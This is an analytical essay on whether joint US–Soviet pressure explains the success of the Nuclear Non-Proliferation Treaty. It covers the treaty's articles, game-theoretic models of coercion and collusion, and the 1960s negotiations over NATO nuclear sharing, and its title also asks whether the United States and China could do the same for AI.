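# Superpower Collusion and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: Did Joint US–Soviet Pressure Make It Work, and Could the United States and China Do the Same for AI?

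## What is the NPT, and what is meant by superpower collusion?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is an agreement among nearly all the world's states to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. Mattelaer, Vansina and Verstraete (2026), in *Outcome Pending Negotiations*, count 191 governments as parties. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never signed, and all of them except South Sudan have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested its first bomb in 2006.

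Scholars disagree about why so many states promised to forgo the most powerful weapon there is. Some think the treaty gave those states a good enough deal. Others think the United States and the Soviet Union, though Cold War enemies, quietly worked together to pressure the states that still wanted a bomb. Whether the United States and China could do something similar for AI depends a good deal on which explanation is right.

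### What the parties promised

The treaty has different rules for states with and without nuclear weapons. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Five states qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. A state that first tested later, as India did in 1974, can join only as a state without nuclear weapons.

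Under Article I, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and not to help or encourage other states to make them. American law had earlier barred transfers to "another country", but the treaty wording also covers military alliances and groups of countries, according to PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025). So the United States could not get around the rule by giving a bomb to an alliance instead of a member country. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to accept nuclear weapons, make them, or seek help in making them.

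Article III requires parties without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The nuclear-weapon states have no such duty for their own plants. Article III also bars all parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially made for processing it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. This applies even if the buyer has never joined the treaty.

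In return, Article IV confirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all parties agree to help one another with equipment, materials and know-how. Article VI requires every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline, and a duty to negotiate is much weaker than a duty to disarm. In *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons (2021) describes the clause as a "watered down" response to calls for a real commitment.

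The treaty's rules make leaving fairly easy. Under Article X, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its "supreme interests". It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and name the events, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal in November 2026 (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Later that month, one member, Ebrahim Azizi, said parliament had already registered withdrawal bills (Церковный, *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении*, 2026).

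The parties also had to decide after twenty-five years whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period, and on 11 May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. They still meet every five years to review it, with mixed results. The May 2026 meeting deadlocked over Iran, and Goodman notes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026) that the 2015 and 2022 meetings had also each broken down over a single regional issue.

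### Bomb material and the power of suppliers

The hard part of building a first nuclear weapon is getting the material for its core, which is either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapon designers usually want around 90 percent. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in mass by only about one percent, so each step in an enrichment plant separates them only slightly and has to be repeated many times. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, but it forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Extracting it requires dissolving dangerously radioactive spent fuel and separating the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing.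 Both routes need large, expensive, specialized plants, and in the 1960s few countries could build them alone.

That gave leverage to whoever sold reactors and fuel. According to Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (2008), the United States and the Soviet Union had a near-monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977. They used it to close a gap in the treaty. At first, a state outside the NPT could buy fuel by accepting inspections only at the plant that would use it, while members had to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. The two suppliers began to demand the same of non-members, which removed most of the advantage of staying out.

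The United States used this leverage on South Korea, which planned in the 1970s to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to stop delivering fuel and equipment for an American reactor being built in South Korea, and promised to keep its troops there, and the French deal fell through. France was willing to sell, so the United States had no monopoly on reprocessing technology, but it prevailed because South Korea needed its reactor supplies and troops.

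### Patrons and clients

Those other things mattered a great deal during the Cold War, the rivalry that divided much of the world into two blocs from the late 1940s until around 1990. The United States led the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), an alliance with Canada and much of Western Europe, and had separate security arrangements with Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and the Philippines. The Soviet Union led the Warsaw Pact, an alliance with the communist states of Eastern Europe. Each superpower gave its clients weapons, money and nuclear technology. It also gave many of them a security guarantee, a promise to defend them with its own nuclear weapons if necessary.

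A security guarantee reduces a client state's need for a bomb and gives the protector something it can take away. The Carnegie Endowment (2010), a Washington research institute, says the superpowers shared an interest in stopping others from getting nuclear weapons and that each also protected other states.

But a threat to abandon a client is weak if the client can find another patron. Suppose Washington tells a friendly government to give up its nuclear program or lose its arms supply. If Moscow then offers the arms, Washington loses a friend and the program continues. Soviet threats can fail in the same way if Washington is ready to welcome the client. Each superpower could therefore undermine the other's efforts, and could even gain a client by doing so. Any explanation of the NPT that relies on pressure has to address this problem.

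### Three explanations of why states joined

The grand bargain explanation is that states joined because the treaty benefited them on balance. They gave up a weapon most of them did not have and got access to peaceful nuclear technology, a promise of disarmament and more security. Mattelaer and colleagues share this reading, describing the NPT as "born in 1968 as a grand bargain". Much of the added security comes from the other members making the same commitment. Gibbons cites a 1962 United Nations inquiry into why states without nuclear weapons might accept such a treaty, in which reciprocity seemed to be a driving force: a government would give up the bomb if its neighbours did too. She also thinks interest in nuclear energy led several states to join in the early years.

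According to the cartel explanation, the states that had nuclear weapons imposed the treaty on the rest to keep their advantage. The treaty's text partly supports this view. The cut-off date prevents any more countries from qualifying as nuclear-weapon states, only the states without nuclear weapons have to accept inspections, and Article VIII lets any nuclear-weapon state that belongs to the treaty block an amendment. Verdier calls the nuclear powers a "cartel", although he doesn't think they relied on force alone. In his account, states that had little to lose by giving up the bomb joined on the treaty's own terms, states that had more to lose got individual promises or threats, and the hardest cases stayed out and faced sanctions. His mathematical model treats the cartel as a single player, which is reasonable for his purposes but doesn't explain how the United States and the Soviet Union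 managed to act together despite being enemies.

Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman proposed the collusion explanation in their 2015 article *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. They argue that the superpowers agreed to press states that wanted nuclear weapons, including their own allies, and not to take advantage when the other did the pressing. Julia Macdonald, reviewing the article in *Article Review Forum 68*, introduced by Maddux (2017), notes that collusion in this theory both spreads the burden of enforcement and protects each superpower from exploitation by the other.

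The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, another of the reviewers, quotes Coe and Vaynman's reasons for using the word "collusion" rather than the more neutral "cooperation". The superpowers reached their understanding in private, they "sometimes acted to disguise it", and it came at the expense of certain other states. This is fairly close to collusion in business, where two rival firms privately agree not to undercut each other's price increases and their customers pay more. If the same firms publicly agreed on a safety standard, they would be cooperating. Much of the NPT diplomacy was open, and the superpowers negotiated the treaty text alongside other governments. "Collusion" refers to the understanding behind the treaty about how to treat states that resisted.

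### A strong form and a mixed form

The theory of superpower collusion has a strong form and a mixed form. In the strong form, states around the world adhered to the treaty because Washington and Moscow pressured them, and the treaty's benefits mattered little. In the more modest mixed form, most states complied willingly, and the superpowers were able to press the others because there were only a few.

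Coe and Vaynman hold a mixed view. They present their theory as a synthesis of the grand bargain and cartel explanations, each of which they consider incomplete. They write in their abstract that widespread nonproliferation requires the superpowers to coerce some states, but that enforcement is "only affordable if most states voluntarily comply".

The two halves of the mixed form need each other. Sweden is a good illustration, though Verdier tells the story for his own purposes. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, informed the United States that his country could develop nuclear weapons "rather quickly and quite easily". He added that Sweden had no wish to, but that its choice would depend on whether West Germany got them. So Swedish restraint was voluntary, and it also depended on somebody restraining West Germany. Take away the pressure on the determined few and some of the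 willing majority may change their minds; then there are more states to press, and pressing them all may cost too much. The historian Hal Brands, in Maddux's collection, likewise treats the expectation that great powers will stop other aspirants as crucial to the theory. (The formal version of this argument belongs with the theory's mechanics.)

This makes the mixed form harder to refute than the strong one. A state that joined willingly counts against the strong form, but the mixed form fits both that state and one that joined under threat. A theory that fits every possible case explains nothing, so the mixed form has to specify which states faced pressure (those that wanted a bomb even when others were giving it up) and how the superpowers treated each other while applying that pressure.

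### What would count as evidence

There is little dispute that the superpowers sometimes colluded. Leopoldo Nuti, the most critical of the reviewers, accepts that they did so once they had agreed on the wording of Article I. He questions what drove them to collude, and the sorting of states into nuclear and non-nuclear with nothing in between. How much of the treaty's success their collusion explains is still an open question. Answering it requires looking at who pressed particular states, what the other superpower did meanwhile, and whether those states then joined.

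States that joined without pressure count against the strong form. Verdier lists Mexico, Ecuador, Peru, Bolivia, Senegal and Morocco among the countries that ratified quickly, and thinks some countries would have settled for much less than the treaty offered. If most members were like these, pressure cannot explain most adherence. If states with active weapons programs gave them up only after threats, even though the treaty's benefits had been available all along, that counts against the grand bargain explanation.

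Establishing collusion requires evidence of Soviet behaviour as well as American pressure. The South Korean case fits the theory, but it fits equally well with the view that American pressure was enough on its own. The clearest sign of collusion would be active help, such as shared intelligence or parallel demands. A superpower's refusal to exploit a quarrel between its rival and the rival's client also counts, provided it had a real opportunity to do so. Moscow had hardly any such opportunity in South Korea because it backed the communist North, so its inaction there is very weak evidence of collusion. If one superpower supplied arms or nuclear help to a state under pressure from the other, that would count against collusion, at least in that case.

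Accession to the NPT is the easiest outcome of joint pressure to check, but perhaps also the easiest to misread. Gibbons recounts that in the late 1970s the Soviets spotted preparations for a nuclear test in South Africa and alerted the Americans, who pressed the South African government to stop. Despite this direct joint action, South Africa joined the NPT only in 1991. Nor did joining guarantee compliance. Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea were all parties when, by Verdier's account, they began to cheat, so the history of a state's weapons program matters as much as the date it joined.

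## How is joint pressure supposed to stop other states from seeking the bomb?

The mixed form of the theory depends on two understandings, one between the superpowers and the willing majority and one between the superpowers themselves. Either can fail while the other holds. Macdonald, summarizing the argument in Maddux's collection, explains that the majority preferred a working treaty to a world full of nuclear powers, while a few "spoilers" wanted the bomb whatever the consequences for everyone else. A superpower can press a spoiler among its own clients only if it expects that its rival won't take advantage.

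Coe and Vaynman based their argument on a game-theoretic model, which describes mathematically how each player chooses the best response to the others. A different model, which Verdier published seven years earlier, covers the terms for each third state in more detail.

### Why there can be only a few spoilers

A hypothetical example illustrates why the number of spoilers matters so much. Suppose twenty states are able to build a bomb. Two want one regardless of what others do. Six will go without if at most one other state builds one, and the remaining twelve will go without if at most five others do. Together, the superpowers can coerce at most four states.

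If the superpowers coerce the two spoilers, none of the twenty states builds a bomb. If they leave the two alone, six more states follow, and once eight have the bomb, the other twelve follow. The superpowers would then have to coerce all twenty, but they can coerce only four. The same would happen with six spoilers at the start, because two would escape coercion and the rest would follow them.

In this example the superpowers press only two of the twenty states, but without that pressure all twenty would have armed. The pressure would also have failed if the other eighteen had been unwilling. So in the mixed form, counting the states under pressure can't settle how much the pressure mattered, and a historian who relied on that count might conclude that pressure explains only a tenth of the outcome. The strong form is easier to check by counting, because the superpowers would have to press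 most of the twenty.

How closely the real world resembles the example depends on how easily willing states change their minds. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe, in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), counts seven states that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974 and two more between 1975 and 1990. Those nine did not prompt a rush of others to follow. Perhaps most governments would have tolerated a lot of proliferation. Or perhaps they worried about one or two particular countries, as Sweden did about West Germany, and didn't much care about the total. In either case, the arrangement could survive a few spoilers getting the bomb, though it probably mattered a great deal which ones.

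### The price of one state's compliance

Verdier works out what it takes to make a given state give up the bomb. He imagines two hostile neighbours facing the cartel of nuclear powers. Each neighbour gains an advantage z if it alone has nuclear weapons, and loses z if only the other has them. Building them costs c. With z = 5 and c = 2, a state can expect these results:

| | Its rival goes without | Its rival builds |
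|---|---|---|
| **It goes without** | 0 | −5 |
| **It builds** | 3 | −2 |

The state is 3 better off building, whatever its rival does. So both states build and end up at −2, although both would have preferred 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The cartel can offer a reward *a* for joining the treaty, such as easier access to nuclear technology. It can threaten a state that stays out with a sanction *d*, such as cutting off its nuclear fuel. It can also threaten a sanction *s* against any member it catches cheating. Inspectors miss a cheater with probability *q*.

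The reward has to make joining at least as good as staying out. If the rival builds, a state that joins and keeps its word gets −z + a, and a state that stays out gets −c − d. The smallest reward that makes these equal is

a = z − c − d.

The answer is the same if the rival goes without. Honest membership also has to be at least as good as cheating. A cheater builds the bomb, collects the reward if the inspectors miss it and suffers the sanction if they don't, so on average it gets −c + qa − (1 − q)s. Setting this equal to −z + a, and substituting for a, gives

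s = (z − c)q/(1 − q) + d.

If q = 0.2 and d = 1, then a = 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 and s = 3 × 0.2/0.8 + 1 = 1.75. When its rival is armed, the state then gets −3 whether it joins honestly, stays out or cheats. Verdier assumes that a state complies when its payoffs are tied, so the cartel does no more than it must.

Poor inspections make cheating much harder to deter. If inspectors miss half of all cheaters, s has to rise to 4, and if they miss four-fifths, it has to rise to 13. A tougher threat against staying out also requires a tougher threat against cheating. Verdier's explanation is that the threat against staying out brings in states that wouldn't otherwise have joined, and these are harder to keep honest. The result also follows from the arithmetic, because a bigger d lets the cartel offer a smaller reward, so a member has less to lose when inspectors catch it.

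Suppose the other superpower shields the state from punishment for staying out. Verdier doesn't consider this case, since his superpowers act as one, but his formula still applies. Without punishment, d = 0, and the reward for joining has to rise from 2 to 3. If the protector also offers help worth 1 if the state refuses the treaty, the reward has to rise to 4, and the state can wait while the two superpowers bid against each other.

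How much this hurts the cartel depends on the cost of threats. Verdier assumes that even a successful threat costs something, because the cartel must first earn a reputation for carrying threats out. Otherwise it could get compliance at no cost by threatening an enormous punishment. One more unit of d saves a unit of reward but requires one more unit of s. If the two threats together cost less than the reward they replace, the cartel should rely on threats alone, which here means d = 3, s = 3.75 and no reward. If they cost more, it should drop d and offer a reward of 3. Using all three tools makes sense only when the costs are exactly equal, and Verdier concedes that this is a "knife-edge" condition. In that case, giving up d costs the cartel nothing overall, because the savings on threats equal the added reward.

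So the dispute between the explanations is partly about whether a superpower sacrifices more by threatening other states or by rewarding them. If threats require less sacrifice, something like the cartel explanation fits; otherwise, the answer is closer to the grand bargain. A rival's promise not to shield clients is valuable mainly in the first case. That case seems plausible for a patron that already supplies a client's weapons or reactor fuel, since it can easily threaten to stop, though actually stopping might lose it an ally.

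### One treaty, side deals and exclusion

Verdier then extends the model to many pairs of rivals. The cartel can make everyone the same offer in a single treaty or negotiate with each state separately. A single offer has to satisfy the most reluctant state in the group, so the others get more than they need. Separate deals avoid that waste, but each one takes time and effort to negotiate.

In an invented example, five states need rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and every negotiation costs 2.5, including the one for the treaty. A treaty that satisfies all five has to pay each of them 5, so it costs 27.5, the same as five separate deals. The cheapest way to bring in all five is a treaty that pays 3 to each of the first three states, plus separate deals with the other two, for 25.5. But if stopping a state from getting the bomb is worth only 7 to the cartel, it will leave out the last state, which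 costs 7.5, unless punishing that state would cost more than 0.5.

By the same reasoning, Verdier sorts states into three tiers: those offered the treaty alone, those offered the treaty plus a side deal, and those excluded and punished. He puts Norway in the middle tier because it ruled out nuclear weapons once it had NATO's protection. Egypt, which he thinks would have pursued the bomb without American diplomacy, is also in that tier. Punishment may never bring the excluded states into the treaty, but without it, staying out would become more attractive to every other state.

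India shows why the cartel may refuse a state's terms for joining. According to Verdier, India's condition was nuclear disarmament by the great powers. Disarming would have weakened the security guarantees that kept middle-tier states in the treaty, so the cartel might have gained India and lost several others.

Vaynman doubts that the treaty's own rewards did much. In a review for Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues' *Forum, No. 8* (2015), she discusses Dane Swango's work on American nuclear assistance. Swango argued that the treaty mostly restated what the United States was already doing, and that it left Washington free to help non-members too, so states had no need to join to get that help. Technology also appealed most to countries that had little of it, and those were not the countries that worried Washington. If Swango is right, the treaty added almost nothing to *a* for many states, and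 either those states had little desire for a bomb or something outside the treaty persuaded them.

The two models also differ on the hardest cases. Verdier expects those states to remain outside the treaty and under sanctions, while Coe and Vaynman expect the superpowers to coerce at least some of them into compliance. The models differ on the easy cases too. In Verdier's table, a state gains 3 by building whether or not its rival builds, so the inducement it needs to give up the bomb doesn't shrink when the rival disarms. Sweden's conditional restraint fits Coe and Vaynman's willing majority much better than it fits that table.

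### Why two rivals might keep the deal

The superpowers face a problem like that of the two hostile neighbours. Each superpower can either restrain its clients and stay out of the other's quarrels, or shield clients that the other is pressing. The numbers below are invented for illustration and do not come from Verdier or from Coe and Vaynman. Each cell gives Washington's result first.

| | Moscow restrains | Moscow shields |
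|---|---|---|
| **Washington restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Washington shields** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the superpowers face this choice only once, each does better by shielding its client whatever the other does, and both end up with 1 instead of 3. But the United States and the Soviet Union faced it with one client after another. Suppose each restrains its clients until the other shields one, and shields its own from then on. A superpower that breaks the deal gains 1 in that round, because it gets 4 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later round, because it gets 1 instead of 3.

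Those losses matter more to a government that cares more about the future. If it counts each round w times as much as the one before, the losses add up to 2w/(1 − w). Breaking the deal brings no net gain if that sum is at least 1, so restraint can last as long as w is at least one-third.

A threshold of one third is fairly low, but it rises quickly under less favourable assumptions. If shielding goes unnoticed for one extra round, w has to be at least about 0.58. If the client is more valuable, so that shielding it brings 6 instead of 4, w has to be at least 0.6. A deal of this kind should therefore be most fragile where help is easy to hide or the client is very valuable.

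Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Mutual shielding can also go on forever, since neither side gains by restraining alone. Restraint also requires both superpowers to value it when it is mutual. Roehrlich, in Maddux's collection, quotes Coe and Vaynman's view that the superpowers could have pushed for the treaty as early as the 1950s, but that until well into the 1960s each saw advantages in letting certain clients have nuclear weapons. If so, the 3s in the table overstate how much they valued mutual restraint during that period.

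Sometimes the superpowers don't need a deal. If Moscow would gain only 2 from shielding a particular American ally, it does better to stay out as long as Washington restrains its own clients and leaves Moscow's alone. If Moscow would lose by shielding the ally, it stays out whatever Washington does, so Washington can press the ally without a deal, as it probably could with South Korea.

### What the theory predicts

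The models lead to several predictions that the historical record can support or contradict.

- The superpowers should press the states that want a bomb even when others are giving it up, and mostly leave the willing majority alone. Heavy pressure on nearly everyone would favour the strong form.
- A superpower should stay out of a quarrel between its rival and the rival's client even when it could profit from joining in. Coe and Vaynman report that a data set of superpower reactions to states that failed to join or comply supports their theory.
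- When one superpower does shield a client, that client should demand more for giving up its program, or simply carry on with it.
- If a spoiler gets the bomb, the countries most afraid of that spoiler should become less willing to go without.
- States in bitter local rivalries should be slower to join, and so should states that can easily afford a weapons program. Poor inspections should also leave more states outside. Verdier tests the effects of rivalry and wealth against the dates of ratification.

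Verdier's article is inconsistent on a further prediction, about how the cost of punishing states that stay out affects membership. In his discussion, he argues that a higher cost should lead the cartel to include more states, so that it has fewer to punish. In his formal conjecture, a higher cost makes exclusion more likely. Both effects are possible. Costly punishment gives the cartel a reason to make better offers, but if the cartel stops punishing, more states will choose to stay out. A fall in membership after sanctions weakened would fit only the second effect.

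Gheorghe predicts that control over nuclear exports should be tightest under a single dominant power, followed by two powers on fairly good terms, then several powers on good terms. Intense rivalry should make control weak between two powers and weaker still among several. In her account, the superpowers competed too intensely to control the market before 1975, when they began working together to organize the suppliers. This seems to conflict with Coe and Vaynman's account, which finds collusion already in the negotiation of the NPT. The superpowers may have agreed on what to demand of other states some years before they could control nuclear exports.

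### What the models leave out

Verdier treats the chance of missing a cheater as a fixed number, but governments can do a lot to change it. He reports that after 1981 Iraq, a member of the treaty, employed seven thousand people on a secret program that inspectors did not find for nearly a decade.

Coe and Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), model two adversaries, one of which can try to arm in secret while the other may not notice. A deal survives only if the risk of losing its benefits outweighs the temptation to arm, and that risk grows with the chance of detection. Accepting monitoring makes a suspected state's cheating easier to detect, but it also exposes military information that would hurt that state in a war. So a state may have a reason to keep inspectors out even if it isn't arming. Better inspections would lower Verdier's q, but they could also make joining less attractive,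 which his formulas leave out.

The models also include too few sellers. Gheorghe describes nuclear exports as a market in which buyers play suppliers off against one another. A buyer that invites four of ten possible suppliers to compete can choose among 210 different groups. Suppliers compete by offering lower prices, bigger reactors that produce more plutonium, and looser rules on use. Threats are much less effective in such a market, because a state under sanctions can still buy an enrichment plant, and a state that has lost a plant to bombing can buy another. In Verdier's formula, an outside supplier that cuts the cost of a bomb from 2 to 1 and makes the sanction for staying out harmless raises the necessary reward from 2 to 4.

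To solve that problem, two superpowers have to control the other sellers as well as leave each other's clients alone. Gheorghe thinks the best method is an export cartel whose members all refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants, and in which any member can block a sale. The need for agreement also makes it hard to punish members that break the rules, and harder as the number of great powers grows. Macdonald points out in Maddux's collection that Coe and Vaynman designed their model for a world with two superpowers, and asks whether a rising power such as China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did.

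The models also treat a state as either having the bomb or not, which is the simplification Nuti objected to. Gheorghe studies one of the cases in between, the "hedger", a state that has enrichment or reprocessing plants and could build a weapon at short notice but has no dedicated weapons program. Vaynman herself notes in Gavin and colleagues' forum that the NPT lets members acquire such technology legally. A hedger could join the treaty, obey it and still be fairly close to a bomb, yet it would count as a complete success in the models.

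Verdier also assumes that everyone knows how badly each state wants nuclear weapons. This rules out bluffing, which seems a serious omission in analyzing side deals. If states that are reluctant to forgo the bomb get better terms, a government has good reason to exaggerate its reluctance, and a superpower may make concessions to a state that would have forgone the bomb without them.

Finally, a superpower's priorities can change while its rival's client is still seeking a bomb. Nuti argues in Maddux's collection that both superpowers put nonproliferation aside when they had more urgent strategic aims. The Quincy Institute, a Washington research organization, wrote in January 2026 that Russia and China now act as "spoilers" that obstruct enforcement. In the illustration with two superpowers, such a change raises the gain from shielding, so a deal that was stable for years can fail even though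 neither superpower has become more short-sighted. But defenders of the theory could blame any failure of restraint on new priorities. To rule that out, a historian needs evidence that the priorities had changed before the superpower let the client go ahead.

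## Why did Washington and Moscow start working together against their own allies' nuclear ambitions?

For most of the 1950s, neither superpower behaved as the collusion explanation requires. The Soviet Union helped China work towards a bomb, cutting off its aid only at the end of the decade, and the United States moved nuclear weapons into Western Europe and trained its allies to use them. Yet by August 1967 the two governments had agreed on most of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Historians can now follow the negotiations almost week by week in declassified papers, but they still disagree about why the two governments changed course.

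### Nuclear sharing and the Multilateral Force

NATO planned to use nuclear weapons early in a war because it did not think it could stop the larger Soviet armies without them. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) describes how a NATO summit agreed in December 1957 to keep stocks of American nuclear warheads in Europe. Americans guarded the warheads, while allied forces trained with the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. The decision to use the warheads stayed with the United States, because crews could arm them only after the US president had released them in wartime to NATO's supreme commander, who was always an American.

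American officials also hoped that nuclear sharing would discourage allies from building their own bombs. Nuti, writing in Maddux's collection, agrees that they hoped this but thinks the policy made Western Europeans more interested in nuclear weapons. He adds that a congressional committee inspected American bases in Europe in 1960 and found that American control over the weapons had become dangerously weak in places.

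The proposed Multilateral Force (MLF) would have taken nuclear sharing further. The United States announced the idea to NATO in December 1960, ten months after France tested its first bomb. By 1963 the plan was a fleet of surface ships carrying nuclear missiles, with crews from several countries. Any NATO member could take part, but one of the main aims was to give West Germany a say in nuclear weapons without letting it have its own. Supporters in Washington therefore saw the MLF as a nonproliferation measure.

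Soviet officials saw the proposed Multilateral Force, a nuclear fleet that NATO members would run jointly, as a step towards a West German bomb. In April 1963 Secretary of State Dean Rusk showed the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a short draft treaty that would have allowed such a force. Dobrynin predicted that West Germany would first get the members to replace unanimous decisions with majority voting, ending the American veto. His worry had some basis, because American policy at the time left open the possibility of a politically united Western Europe one day taking over the force.

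Even so, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was ready to compromise. In October 1963 he told his Warsaw Pact allies that he would not oppose NATO's sharing arrangements if a treaty kept West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. The Polish leader, Władysław Gomułka, objected strongly and wanted the treaty to ban multilateral forces explicitly. East Germany asked Moscow at least to keep up its public opposition. A few weeks later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told President Kennedy that the Soviets would sign if the United States dropped the MLF.

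The bargain was rather lopsided because it mainly restrained the nuclear ambitions of West Germany, an American ally. Moscow's allies Poland and East Germany were pressing it to be tougher on West Germany, and neither was asking for a bomb of its own. China did want one, but by 1963 it had made clear that it would not join any nonproliferation agreement.

### Cooperation before collusion

In the same collection, Roehrlich asks how earlier superpower cooperation fits Coe and Vaynman's account, in which each side saw advantages in arming certain clients until well into the 1960s. Her examples are the creation of the IAEA between 1953 and 1957 and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

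The superpowers could build a nonproliferation institution together without restraining their own clients, as they did with the IAEA in 1957. NATO agreed on its nuclear stockpile that same year. The American government was also promoting peaceful nuclear technology abroad through its Atoms for Peace program, which many historians think made proliferation easier. Roehrlich points out that background papers from the Johnson administration left that program out when they claimed that every American government since 1945 had opposed the spread of nuclear weapons.

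The IAEA's founding is poor evidence of collusion, but it made later collusion easier. In December 1964 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued that a nonproliferation treaty should include IAEA safeguards. His experience with Soviet officials at the IAEA had convinced him that Moscow would probably accept them.

The test ban fit the theory more closely. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so a new nuclear power that joined could test only underground, which is more difficult. American officials had come to see limits on testing as a way to slow proliferation. Kennedy also instructed Averell Harriman, his negotiator at the Moscow talks in July 1963, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest.

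That attempt failed, but it shows that Washington was prepared to work with Moscow against China, a former Soviet client, more than a year before China had a bomb. So the change Coe and Vaynman describe looks more gradual than their account suggests, at least on the American side.

### China's test and the argument in Washington

China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, two days after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power. According to *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* (Dalton, 2026), the French and Chinese tests started a contentious debate in Washington over whether the United States should try to stop all further proliferation, allow a few more allies to have the bomb, or learn to live with many nuclear powers.

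The choice was not obvious to the senior officials making it. *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, a U.S. Department of State history (2018), describes a meeting on 23 November 1964 at which Rusk asked whether the United States should continue to oppose proliferation, and why it should be the country that would have to use nuclear weapons against China. He suggested that it might sometimes be desirable for Japan and India to have their own. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, doubted that either could ever build a suitable deterrent. Seaborg saw no alternative to opposing proliferation, because he thought any other policy would mean a loss of American control. Rusk agreed in the end that the policy should continue.

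President Johnson gave the larger question to a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense. In January 1965 the committee unanimously recommended preventing further proliferation, including by friendly countries. It warned that American influence would decline as more countries acquired nuclear weapons. But Johnson kept the report secret, and in April his senior advisers still supported the MLF if enough European allies wanted it. They did decide to offer the Soviets a treaty that would neither permit nor forbid giving control of nuclear weapons to a group of states.

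Meanwhile, the MLF was failing for reasons that had little to do with nonproliferation. France opposed it because it would strengthen American leadership of NATO. Britain proposed a different force in early 1965, and Johnson concluded that no plan would satisfy both the British and the West Germans. He had already told officials to stop pressing the allies to agree. He leaked his own classified memorandum to a newspaper to make sure that the Soviets and the MLF's supporters in the State Department noticed.

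In mid-1965, McNamara offered the allies a part in planning how NATO might use nuclear weapons, as a substitute for joint ownership of them. Officials called this the "software" solution, as opposed to "hardware" such as the Multilateral Force (MLF). It made a deal with Moscow possible, because the United States could now give up joint ownership and still offer West Germany a part in nuclear planning.

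### The deal on Articles I and II

The formal negotiations took place in Geneva in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which American and Soviet delegates co-chaired and which included eight countries outside both alliances. In August 1965 the United States submitted a draft that prohibited putting nuclear weapons under the national control of a non-nuclear state, as well as any step that would increase the total number of states and organizations with independent power to use them. The draft would have allowed a jointly owned fleet with an American veto. It would also have allowed a European force that took over Britain's arsenal, because that force would have replaced Britain as a nuclear power without increasing the total.

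The Soviet draft of September 1965 denied non-nuclear states any right to "participate in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons". Spurgeon Keeny of the White House staff thought this would prohibit NATO's existing arrangements as well as the MLF. But he guessed Moscow might drop the language about existing arrangements if Washington gave up the MLF. A year later the superpowers made roughly that trade.

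William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, began preparing the West Germans to give up on a hardware solution. According to a declassified American paper held by the National Security Archive, a research organization in Washington, he told two West German ministers in Bonn in July 1966 that official policy had not changed, but that he personally saw no sense in holding out for hardware. On 22 September, Rusk and Gromyko agreed in New York to draft Articles I and II together, although Washington did not yet have West Germany's clear consent. Four days later, the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, told Johnson that nobody expected a hardware solution any longer.

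The negotiators had a text in about a week. The Soviets dropped wording that could have prohibited allied training, nuclear planning or the stationing of American warheads on allied territory. The Americans accepted the ban on transfers to groups of states, which ruled out the MLF. Both sides understood that the treaty would not restrict what they did in a general war. By December they had agreed on nearly everything except safeguards.

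This episode supports Coe and Vaynman's description of the understanding as partly hidden. The day after Gromyko agreed to joint drafting, the Soviet delegation at the United Nations publicly accused the United States of leaving loopholes for West Germany. In private, Gromyko kept negotiating and soon made an important concession, agreeing that the treaty would cover warheads but not the aircraft and missiles that deliver them.

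Washington also needed Moscow not to contradict its view that NATO's arrangements were legal, because the treaty text did not mention them. In April 1967 Foster gave the Soviet delegation a written summary of the American interpretation. The Soviets made no comment and, by Alberque's account, never raised NATO again in the negotiations. The American government entered the summary in the congressional record on 9 July 1968, eight days after the treaty opened for signature.

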